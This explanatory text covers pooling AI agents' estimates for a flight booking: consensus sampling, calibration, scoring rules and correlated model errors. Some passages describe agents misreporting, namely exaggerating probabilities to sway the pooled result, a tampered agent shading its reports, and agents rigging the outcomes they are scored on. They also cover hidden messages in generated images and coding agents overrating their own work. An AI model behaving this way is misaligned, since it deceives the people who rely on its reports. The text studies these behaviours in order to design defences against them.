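A system can decline to act on some sets of estimates. For example, it could book a flight only if every agent assigns that flight an expected utility of at least 0.5. Only the refundable flight in the table qualifies. If the minimum were 0.6, no flight would qualify and the system would book nothing.

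Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a rule of this kind for cases where some agents may be faulty or hostile. Their main concern is harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The rule therefore uses only samples from each agent and the probability that each agent would produce a given output, without any judgment of whether the output is harmful.

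The designer chooses a number s, the number of agents out of k assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. The designer also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k agents at random and draw a proposal from it.
2. Look up the probability that each agent gives this proposal.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the proposal with a probability equal to the result.
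4. If the proposal is rejected, start another round. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose s is 2 and three agents each recommend a flight to Ana at random, with the probabilities below. These probabilities are over flights, not value hypotheses.

| Flight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance if proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
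| Cheap | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 30% |
| Fast | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 19% |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |

The chance that a round proposes and accepts a particular flight is the average of all three probabilities times the chance of acceptance. This product equals the average of the two lowest probabilities, which is 0.10 for the cheap flight, 0.05 for the fast one and 0.20 for the middling one. Each round therefore has a 35% chance of producing a booking, and the chance of abstaining after three rounds is 0.65³, or 27%. The overall chance of booking is 41% for the middling flight, 21% for the cheap one and 10% for the fast one.

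Kalai and colleagues guarantee that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest agents, where R is the number of rounds. Suppose the fast flight is a scam, and three agents have a 0%, 70% and 10% chance of booking it. The two safest agents have an average risk of 5%, so with three rounds the limit is 15%. The actual risk is about 10%. Following a randomly chosen agent would result in booking the scam 27% of the time.

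The proof adds up the probabilities of all harmful outputs in a round. Each is the average of the s lowest probabilities the agents assign to that output, so it can't exceed the average over any s agents, including the s safest. Repeating this for R rounds multiplies the risk by at most R.

An agent gains little by pushing harder for the scam. If agent 2 recommends the fast flight with certainty, the two lowest probabilities for that flight are still 0 and 0.1, so the system books it 5% of the time in each round, as before. Agent 2's certainty mainly removes its support from the other flights, which lowers the chance of any booking to 20% per round. After three rounds, the system abstains 51% of the time.

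The guarantee against harm holds however much the agents disagree, but the rule is useful only if the safe agents often give substantial probability to the same outputs. That is plausible for a choice among a few flights. For long texts, even harmless language models may almost never give the same text a similar probability, and the rule would then abstain nearly every time. Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The rule never returned a picture with a hidden number, and it abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the third source gave its own picture a probability of one, which made that picture stand out.

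For Ana, the rule is better suited to preventing harmful bookings than to finding the best flight. Suppose only agent 3 knows that she has to stop in Lyon, and it recommends a flight that the other two would never propose. The two lowest probabilities for that flight are zero, so the system never books it. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because an agent that is alone in proposing something could have a brilliant idea or be malicious. The rule also doesn't help if most of the agents make the same mistake.

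Abstention by individual agents can also mislead. In Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform whose effect depends on which of two situations arises. Both think the probability of the first situation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The reform would give Ann 30 in the first situation and −70 in the second, and would give Bob −70 in the first and 30 in the second. The status quo gives each of them 0.

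Neither Ann nor Bob is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. The reform is worth 10 to Ann if the first situation has a probability of 0.8, and 10 to Bob if that probability is 0.2. But their average utility from the reform is −20 in both situations. Even people with identical ranges of belief can therefore withhold judgment for opposite reasons. If two of Ana's agents report that they can't rule out a flight, the system shouldn't count that as two votes for the flight.

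### Asking Ana or keeping her options open

Abstaining protects Ana from a bad booking, but it doesn't get her a flight, and fares may rise in the meantime. Abstaining is more useful if it leads the system to ask her a question. We can calculate the question's value by comparing the best expected utility with and without her answer.

Suppose the system can ask Ana either "Do you want a balance of price and speed?" or "If you had to choose, would you take the cheap flight or the fast one?" She answers truthfully, and if she wants a balance, she is equally likely to give either answer to the second question. The table shows the expected utility of the best booking, before any deduction for bothering her.

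| | Agent 1 or agent 2 alone | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book without asking | 0.825 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Ask whether she wants a balance | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Ask whether she prefers cheap or fast | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.80 |

The second question under the logarithmic pool shows how these numbers are calculated. If Ana answers "cheap", B is ruled out, and the probabilities of A and C become 0.60 and 0.40. The cheap flight then has an expected utility of 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. If she answers "fast", the same holds for the fast flight.

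A question is worth much more to the system than to either agent alone. If interrupting Ana counts as a loss of 0.15, neither agent would ask either question, because each is confident enough to book its own favourite. The system should ask, since the agents' disagreement shows that this confidence isn't justified.

The agents also agree that the question about balance is the better one, yet both pools rank the question about cheap and fast flights higher. The linear pool can override the agents because it preserves only shared rankings of complete plans, and their plans differ. If Ana answers that she doesn't want a balance, agent 1 would book the cheap flight and agent 2 the fast one. The question about balance leaves their main disagreement unresolved, so the system should ask about that disagreement directly.

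If Ana can't answer in time, the system can book something it can change later. So far the refundable flight's 0.52 has left out the value of being able to cancel. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Ana will reply before the other fares expire, and that switching flights costs the equivalent of 0.10. The system books the refundable flight, asks whether she prefers cheap or fast, and switches if she replies. Under the logarithmic pool, this plan is worth

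$$0.8 \times (0.80 - 0.10) + 0.2 \times 0.52 = 0.66$$

Keeping the options open while waiting for a reply is better than booking the middling flight immediately, which is worth 0.58. The plan is worth 0.72 under the linear pool, so the same first step is now best under both pools. Under the logarithmic pool, the system should keep the options open if the chance of a timely reply is above about one in three, and otherwise book the middling flight at once.

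Asking Ana and keeping her options open protect against different mistakes. A question about price and speed helps only if one of the hypotheses is close to the truth. A refundable ticket also helps if Ana wants something neither agent has thought of, such as not travelling at all.

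## Calibration and honest reports

Expected utilities are only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute them. So far the system has used its agents' probabilities as reported, but an agent that reports 0.70 may be overconfident or may have a reason to report something other than what it believes.

### Calibration, sharpness and scoring rules

An agent is calibrated if the events to which it gives a certain probability happen with that frequency. Suppose Ana takes the cheapest flight on 50 of 100 trips, and before each trip three agents estimate the probability that she will. The first always gives 0.5. The second gives 0.8 for 50 of the trips, and she takes the cheapest flight on 40 of them. It gives 0.2 for the other 50, and she takes the cheapest flight on 10 of them. The third sorts the trips in the same way but gives 0.95 and 0.05.

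| Probabilities given | Calibration error | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The table lists expected calibration error, the measure of calibration error that most studies use. It groups similar forecasts, measures the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

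A forecaster that always gives 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated but is no help in booking a flight. It lacks sharpness, which for a yes-or-no event means giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

A scoring rule measures both qualities with one number. If p is the probability that the agent gave to what happened, the quadratic penalty, or Brier score, is (1 − p)², and the logarithmic penalty is −log p. Both rules are proper, which means that an agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. If an agent believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected quadratic penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, the expected quadratic penalty rises to 0.25, and the expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.61 to 0.76.

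Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty is 1 − p, the same agent expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports honestly and 0.30 if it claims to be certain, so it does better by claiming certainty.

The two proper rules differ most in how they treat false certainty. The quadratic penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if something happens that the agent gave zero probability. In logarithmic pooling, one agent's zero vetoes a hypothesis, so a designer who uses it may want the logarithmic penalty to discourage zeros.

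### Why averages are too timid

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough, provided that at least two of them have nonzero weight. This happens in the earlier example, where two calibrated agents with independent signals both report 0.8 and the right probability is 0.94.

For two agents and a yes-or-no event, the proof takes a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the agents' reports. Among the cases in which a calibrated agent reports 0.8, Y averages 0.8, and the same holds for every other report. Over all cases, the average of Y × p<sub>1</sub> therefore equals the average of p<sub>1</sub>², and likewise for agent 2. Now let p be the pool, with weights w and 1 − w. Writing E for the average over all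 cases, a little algebra gives

$$E[(Y - p)\,p] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1 - p_2)^2]$$

If the pool were calibrated, the left-hand side would be zero. The right-hand side is positive unless the agents always agree, so the pool can't be calibrated.

The sign also shows the direction of the error. Each agent is right on average, so the pool is too. A positive left-hand side therefore means that the event happens more often than the pool predicts when the pool is high and less often when it is low, so the pool stays too close to the middle.

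Gneiting and Ranjan extend the result to numerical quantities, such as the most Ana would pay. If a forecast is calibrated, the fraction of its probability that lies below the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a variance of 1/12. The pool's fraction is the weighted average of the agents' fractions, and its variance is lower than 1/12 when those fractions are not perfectly correlated. The true value therefore falls near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, which means the distribution is too wide.

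This is consistent with the earlier finding that averaging is exactly right when the agents' reports describe alternative readings of a message, because agents in that situation aren't calibrated. Suppose each agent reports 0.8 or 0.2 equally often, independently of the other, and each agent's reading is equally likely to be the right one. When agent 1 reports 0.8, the event has a probability of 0.8 if agent 1's reading is right and 0.5 on average if agent 2's is, so it happens 65% of the time. The same holds for agent 2, so both agents are overconfident, and averaging their reports corrects this.

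### Extremizing, recalibration and learned weights

The simplest repair is extremizing. The system averages the agents' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor a greater than one:

$$\log \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{a}{n} \sum_i \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With two agents and an even prior, a factor of a = 1 gives the logarithmic pool and a = 2 gives the multiplicative pool. The right factor for calibrated agents therefore depends on how much of their evidence they share.

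Extremizing does harm when the agents are overconfident. Suppose two agents with independent evidence both report 0.9, but each is right only 70% of the time when it reports that number. The correct probability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. Multiplying the average log-odds by two gives 0.99, and even the plain average of 0.90 is too high. The right factor is about 0.77, which moves the average towards 0.5. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call this anti-extremizing and derive rules that can move the average in either direction.

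Gneiting and Ranjan think linear pools do well in practice partly because averaging widens forecasts, and individual forecasts are often too narrow. But averaging doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that pools tend to be underconfident when their members differ a lot, but may stay overconfident when the members are overconfident and alike. For underconfident pools, *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes discarding the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging the rest, which narrows the combined forecast.

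A system with a record of past cases can learn the correction instead of guessing it. Ranjan and Gneiting put the average through an S-shaped curve, taken from the beta distribution, and fit the curve to past outcomes. One such curve, 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.80 into 0.94, which almost exactly corrects the average of the two independent signals. A common alternative, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. Either method can also correct overconfidence, because the data determine whether the estimates become more or less extreme.

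The system can also learn the agents' weights from past cases. If the weights don't have to sum to one, the same step can correct a general tendency among the agents to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

### Tests on language models

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions about future events. Extremizing the forecasts by multiplying their log-odds by √3 made them worse, raising the Brier score by 1.7%. Averaging ten runs of the same model improved them, lowering the score by 6.6%. The extra runs add little new evidence, but averaging them removes some of the randomness in the model's answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also found large gains from averaging, mostly from the first handful of forecasts.

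Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement, 9.3%, by training a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for related questions. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%. A system that collects only its agents' probabilities may therefore discard much of the information that could correct them.

Learned weights did well in the largest of these comparisons. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker forecasters could together match the best one. They divided 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and tried every pair that excluded the best forecaster. They learned the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. With a learned linear pool, at least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups.

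That figure overstates how well the method works, because it counts only the best pair in each group, and nobody knew which pair that was before seeing the test results. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the best forecaster. The advantage over equal weights is clearer, since only 6% of pairs matched or beat the best forecaster when weighted equally. Learned weights also beat both members of the pair 96% of the time, compared with 66% for equal weights. Calibration was usually good too, and 69% of pairs had a calibration error no higher than the best forecaster's. Adding a third model helped in one more group, and adding a fourth or fifth did not help further.

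Pooling can also do worse than using the best single model. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions about new ventures, and every ensemble, including one of the top three models and one of all 20, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. The ensembles combined rankings with fixed rules such as Borda counts, so weaker models moved the combined ranking away from the strongest model's.

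When agents talk to each other before reporting, the system has to account for the information they have shared. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models debate questions from five benchmarks. They recalibrated each model's confidence and, when the two models agreed, added their log-odds, as a multiplicative pool does. The result was overconfident, so they multiplied the sum by a discount fitted to separate data. The fitted discount was below one in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In one protocol, it cut the calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence was measured by the probability of the models' text, and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated their own confidence.

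A discount of 0.5 would have given the logarithmic pool, so 0.65 is a compromise closer to that pool than to the multiplicative one. If two calibrated agents both report 0.8, a discount of 0.65 gives 0.86. This is still extremizing, because it multiplies the average log-odds by 1.3. Mild extremizing suited these models, but Elahi and colleagues had already corrected each model's overconfidence.

Uncorrected agents can be very overconfident, particularly about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. Another agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

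| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If two GPT reviewers both reported 73%, a multiplicative pool with an even prior would turn that into 88%, even further from 35%.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for an estimate before the work began. Taking the lower of the two estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked slightly better, with errors of 0.30 for GPT and 0.24 for Claude. Part of the benefit of taking the lower estimate is mechanical. The rule can never raise an estimate, so it helps almost any agent that is too optimistic and would harm one that is too cautious.

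Platt scaling did far better on this measure, reducing GPT's calibration error to 0.01, but it couldn't make the reviewer better at telling good solutions from bad ones. Given one working solution and one faulty one, the GPT reviewer gave the working one a higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recalibrated estimates from such a reviewer have to stay fairly close to 35% for every task. They accurately reflect how little the reviewer can distinguish between solutions, which is useful if the system can then ask a human.

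### What calibration means for values

In these experiments, every forecast eventually had a right answer, but the system can judge estimates of Ana's values only by her later choices, corrections and endorsements.

The system can still turn value hypotheses into predictions and score those. Suppose Ana has to choose between the cheap and the fast flight from the first table, and both agents use the Boltzmann model with β = 0.3. She picks the cheap flight with probability 0.95 under A, 0.05 under B and 0.50 under C. Each agent weights these by its own probabilities for the three hypotheses, so agent 1 predicts the cheap flight with probability 0.79 and agent 2 with probability 0.21. If she picks it, agent 1's quadratic penalty is 0.04 and agent 2's is 0.63.

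This score tests each agent's view of Ana's values together with its model of how she chooses. Two agents can attribute different values and different errors to her but make the same predictions, and so always earn the same score, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

Even well-calibrated predictions of Ana's choices can leave open which flight to book. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for a set of reward functions that represents many people. For any two options, the share of reward functions that favour one should match the share of people who prefer it. The paper notes that infinitely many different mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares. Its standard concerns a population, so it applies to Ana only by analogy, with probabilities in place of shares, but the same ambiguity arises.

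Suppose one agent thinks Ana is equally likely to rank three flights, from best to worst, as cheap, middling, fast or as fast, middling, cheap. Another agent thinks she is equally likely to rank them as middling, cheap, fast or as fast, cheap, middling. Both agents give even odds for every pair of flights, so no record of choices between two flights can tell the agents apart. But the first agent is certain that the middling flight is never her favourite, while the second thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Offering her all three flights at once would help show which agent is right.

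Corrections and endorsements have their own bias, because people don't react to everything. Suppose the system books the right flight 70% of the time, and Ana complains about only half of the wrong ones. If silence counts as approval, the system appears to be right 85% of the time, and an agent that reports 85% confidence will look perfectly calibrated.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models predict one person's preferences. The flight task of Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy, but its users were simulated. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) used data from real readers of a Luxembourgish news site. Language models predicted whether a reader would like or dislike a comment, given 3 to 71 of that reader's earlier reactions. The test covered 783 readers and 13,759 reactions.

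| Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the reader's past reactions that were likes | 59% | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B, untrained for the task | 54% | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76% | 0.006 |

The untrained model did worse than a simple count of past likes. Its confidence averaged 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, so it was almost no guide to accuracy. Fine-tuning on the reactions of 3,247 other readers corrected most of this. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, without training for the task, was right 69% of the time, but its interface doesn't provide the probabilities needed to check its calibration. The larger of two untrained Ministral models was more accurate but worse calibrated than the smaller one, so a designer can't assume that a more accurate agent reports more trustworthy probabilities.

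A like is some evidence of a person's values, but it is only one click on one day. Schwager and colleagues argue that such an action is a single draw from a range of things the person might plausibly have done. A calibrated prediction of 0.7 could mean that the person's taste is fixed but the model's estimate of it is uncertain, or that the person would click "like" on seven days out of ten. Only the first kind of uncertainty is a reason to ask Ana a question.

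The fine-tuned model is also calibrated across readers, but not necessarily for any one reader. Suppose half of a large group like such comments 90% of the time and the other half like them 50% of the time. If the model gives 0.7 for everyone, it is calibrated for the group but wrong about each person in it. Ana can't supply enough data to check calibration for her alone. With 20 bookings, the observed frequency of something that happens 70% of the time will often be off by 10 percentage points and sometimes by 20. The system will usually have to base its corrections on other users' data and assume that Ana resembles them.

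Research on recommendation systems suggests another problem for pooling, though only by analogy. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their recommendations with whether the items existed in the catalogue, not with whether users liked them. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition, while accuracy varied by 60 percentage points. Much of the variation in confidence came from which model was used, with Claude averaging about 73 and Mistral about 85. If stated confidence about Ana behaves the same way, a pool that uses it unadjusted will give more weight to whichever model habitually reports higher numbers.

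### Exaggerated reports

Recalibration assumes that an agent's errors are honest and regular. An agent that wants to influence the pooled estimate can change its reports to suit the situation. Suppose agent 1 believes there is a 0.6 probability that Ana wants a refundable ticket, agent 2 reports 0.4, and the system averages the two reports. Agent 1 can bring the average to 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) show in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* that when two agents' reports are averaged, each agent's best reply is twice its own belief minus the other's report, capped at 0 and 1. If agent 2 believes the probability is 0.4 and agent 1 reports 0.8, agent 2 would report 0, and agent 1 would then raise its report to 1. Neither would then gain by changing its report, and the average would be 0.5.

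Here the exaggeration cancels out, because the average would also have been 0.5 if both agents had been honest. In other cases it destroys information. If the agents believe 0.6 and 0.9, they end up reporting 0.2 and 1, so the average is 0.6 instead of 0.75 and the more confident agent's extra evidence has no effect. With any number of agents, the result is the median of their true beliefs and a set of evenly spaced numbers, which Chambers and colleagues describe as phantom voters. With two agents, the only phantom voter is at 0.5.

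The same analysis applies to three hypotheses. Ana's agent 1 started with probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25 for A, B and C, and agent 2 started with 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. When both exaggerate, agent 1 reports 0.85, 0 and 0.15, and agent 2 reports 0, 0.85 and 0.15. The average for C, the hypothesis they agreed on, falls from 0.25 to 0.15. With the scores in the first table, the middling flight's lead over the others shrinks from 0.75 to 0.06.

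Agents can exaggerate even when they all want the group to do well, as in the model of Chambers and colleagues. Each agent there in effect wants the pooled probabilities to get the best logarithmic score, and it exaggerates because it thinks the others are mistaken and doesn't treat their reports as evidence. A designer could accidentally recreate this situation by rewarding every agent for the pool's accuracy.

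Changing the pooling rule doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. With an equal-weight logarithmic pool, agent 1 would report 0.77 instead of 0.8 in the first example. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that, on one measure of closeness between probabilities, a continuous, externally Bayesian rule that preserves unanimity can resist manipulation only if it follows a single expert. It also cites an impossibility theorem by Dietrich and List about manipulating one proposition at a time.

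The logic behind that theorem combines two earlier results. A rule that can't be manipulated must satisfy independence, and with more than two hypotheses, independence and unanimity preservation allow only linear pools. But any agent whose weight is between 0 and 1 can manipulate a linear pool by exaggerating, so the only rule left is a dictatorship, where one agent has all the weight.

When there is a single number to estimate, the median gives agents no incentive to misreport, and Dietrich and List show that the same holds for any rule that picks the report at a fixed position in the order, such as the second lowest. Because the median depends only on the order of the reports, it is also the same whether the system works with probabilities or log-odds. For a quantity such as Ana's budget, the system can take the median at each threshold, pooling the agents' probabilities that she would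 pay at most €300, then at most €400, and so on. These medians never decrease as the threshold rises, so they form a proper distribution. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) studies rules of this kind and gives an impossibility result for agents that care about the total difference between the pooled probabilities and their own.

### Scoring each agent separately

The system can use a proper scoring rule to reward each agent for the accuracy of its own report rather than the accuracy of the pooled estimate. If an agent cares only about that reward, its best strategy is to report honestly, whatever the others report and however the system pools the reports. This removes the problem that Chambers and colleagues describe.

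The quadratic rule doesn't fully restrain an agent that has a stake in the booking, such as one that an airline has tampered with. Misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the misstatement. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 adds 0.04 to the expected penalty and moves a two-agent average by 0.1, while reporting 0.61 adds only 0.0001 and still moves the average by 0.005. When the misstatement is small enough, the added penalty is negligible compared with the influence gained, so an agent with any stake in the result has a reason to misreport slightly. Larger rewards for accuracy make the agent's best misstatement smaller but never reduce it to zero.

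Competition between agents can also bring exaggeration back. Suppose the system keeps whichever agent scores better on Ana's next choice, and both agents believe there is a 60% chance she will pick a given option. If both report 0.6, they tie. If one reports 0.61 instead, it wins whenever she picks that option, which it expects to happen 60% of the time. The system can avoid this by rewarding each agent for its own scores over many choices, without comparing it with the others.

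Agents may also be able to influence the outcomes they are scored on. An agent that predicts Ana will take the cheapest flight can improve its score by showing her only cheap flights. Scores should therefore count only predictions about choices that the agent didn't arrange. Each agent is scored separately, so two agents can both score well even if they make their mistakes on the same trips.

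## Errors that the agents share

Agents can correct one another's mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for combining many opinions is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the agents vote on whether Ana would accept a night flight, and each is right about such questions 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three agents is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 25 98%. As the panel grows, the share of agents that are right settles near 70%, so the chance that the majority is right approaches one. If each agent is right less than half the time, a large panel's majority is almost always wrong.

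*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to committees of language models, again on the condition that their errors are independent. Agents that come from similar models or have read the same email are unlikely to meet this condition.

Suppose that on 20% of questions something misleads every agent, perhaps a joke of Ana's that they all take literally. On the other 80%, each agent is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the panel's accuracy can't exceed 80%. Nine agents almost reach that limit, so even a thousand would add very little.

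*Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes of error limit how accurate the majority of a large panel can be only if they sometimes push the agents' accuracy below one half. If each agent is right 80% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 60% on the harder half, the agents' errors are correlated, but the majority of a large enough panel is still almost always right.

### The effective number of agents

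The cost of correlation is easiest to calculate when the agents estimate a quantity, such as Ana's budget. Suppose there are n agents, each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error has n terms for the individual agents and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

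With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n. The average is therefore as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent agents, called the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Suppose ten agents estimate Ana's budget, each with a typical error of €50. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of €16. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ of 0.4, the effective number of agents is 2.2, meaning that the average is only as accurate as that of 2.2 independent agents, and its typical error is €34. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, so the typical error can't fall below about €32.

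The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992) with applying it to voting. For votes, it describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, which doesn't determine how often the majority is correct. It also leaves out constant errors. If every agent always puts Ana's budget €100 too low, the average is also €100 too low.

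We can also use the effective number to weight the agents in the generalised pool of Koliander and colleagues. If the errors follow bell curves with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair, each agent should get a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so the weights sum to the effective number. The result is the multiplicative pool at zero correlation and the logarithmic pool at perfect correlation.

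### How correlated language models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

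The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about one time in eleven.

Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. A shared bias explains part of the rest, because the models tended to flag contradictions where people saw none. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the study used the correct answers to set the weights.

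Correlation can be even higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 among three voters in trading signals from language models, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if they were independent.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the models collectively know the answers, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models can recover them. The first claim is doubtful, because with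 four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors can also come from missing information. Of the five questions that every model got wrong, one was about a government resolution that the models had not been shown. Two others were ambiguous or depended on a disputed point of law. If none of Ana's agents can see her work calendar, they could all choose the wrong day.

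### Questions that every agent gets wrong

A system that must return one of its agents' answers can't be right when all those answers are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of voting or of choosing which model to trust on each problem could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy.

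This rate can't be worked out from the correlations between pairs of agents. In the panel from earlier, each agent is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the other half. In a second panel, all the agents are wrong on 2% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 71.4% of the time. In both panels, each agent is right 70% of the time overall, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.048. With nine agents, the first panel is unanimously wrong about once in 7,600 questions and the second about once in 50. Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate for any panel of three or more agents. On the mathematics problems, statistical models fitted to the correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of problems, less than half the true rate.

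The form of the question also affects how often agents fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model answered each question correctly when the options were given, but all the models got the same ten questions wrong without them. Some of this difference is luck, since a model can guess the right answer from a list, but it still suggests that agents drafting an itinerary from scratch are more likely to fail together than agents choosing among four flights.

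Pooling probabilities can sometimes get past Chen's limit, because it can select an option that no agent recommended, such as the middling flight in the first example. This works only if the agents give the right hypothesis some probability.

### When voting helps

Whether voting looks useful depends on what we compare it with. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined the votes of 17 models that answer questions about pictures, weighting each vote by the model's accuracy. The models' errors were so correlated that all 17 were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. The table below compares two of Bugaud's tests with the two studies above.

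| Test | Average model | Vote | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of sentences (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Pictures, first test (Bugaud) | 78.7% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Pictures, second test (Bugaud) | 57.6% | 64.0% | 64.3% |

Voting beat the average model every time, by 4 to 10 percentage points, but never beat the best model by more than half a point. Someone who knows which agent is best should usually use that one. In these tests, though, the best model was identified only from its results. When Ana has made too few bookings to show which agent is best, voting protects against picking a bad one.

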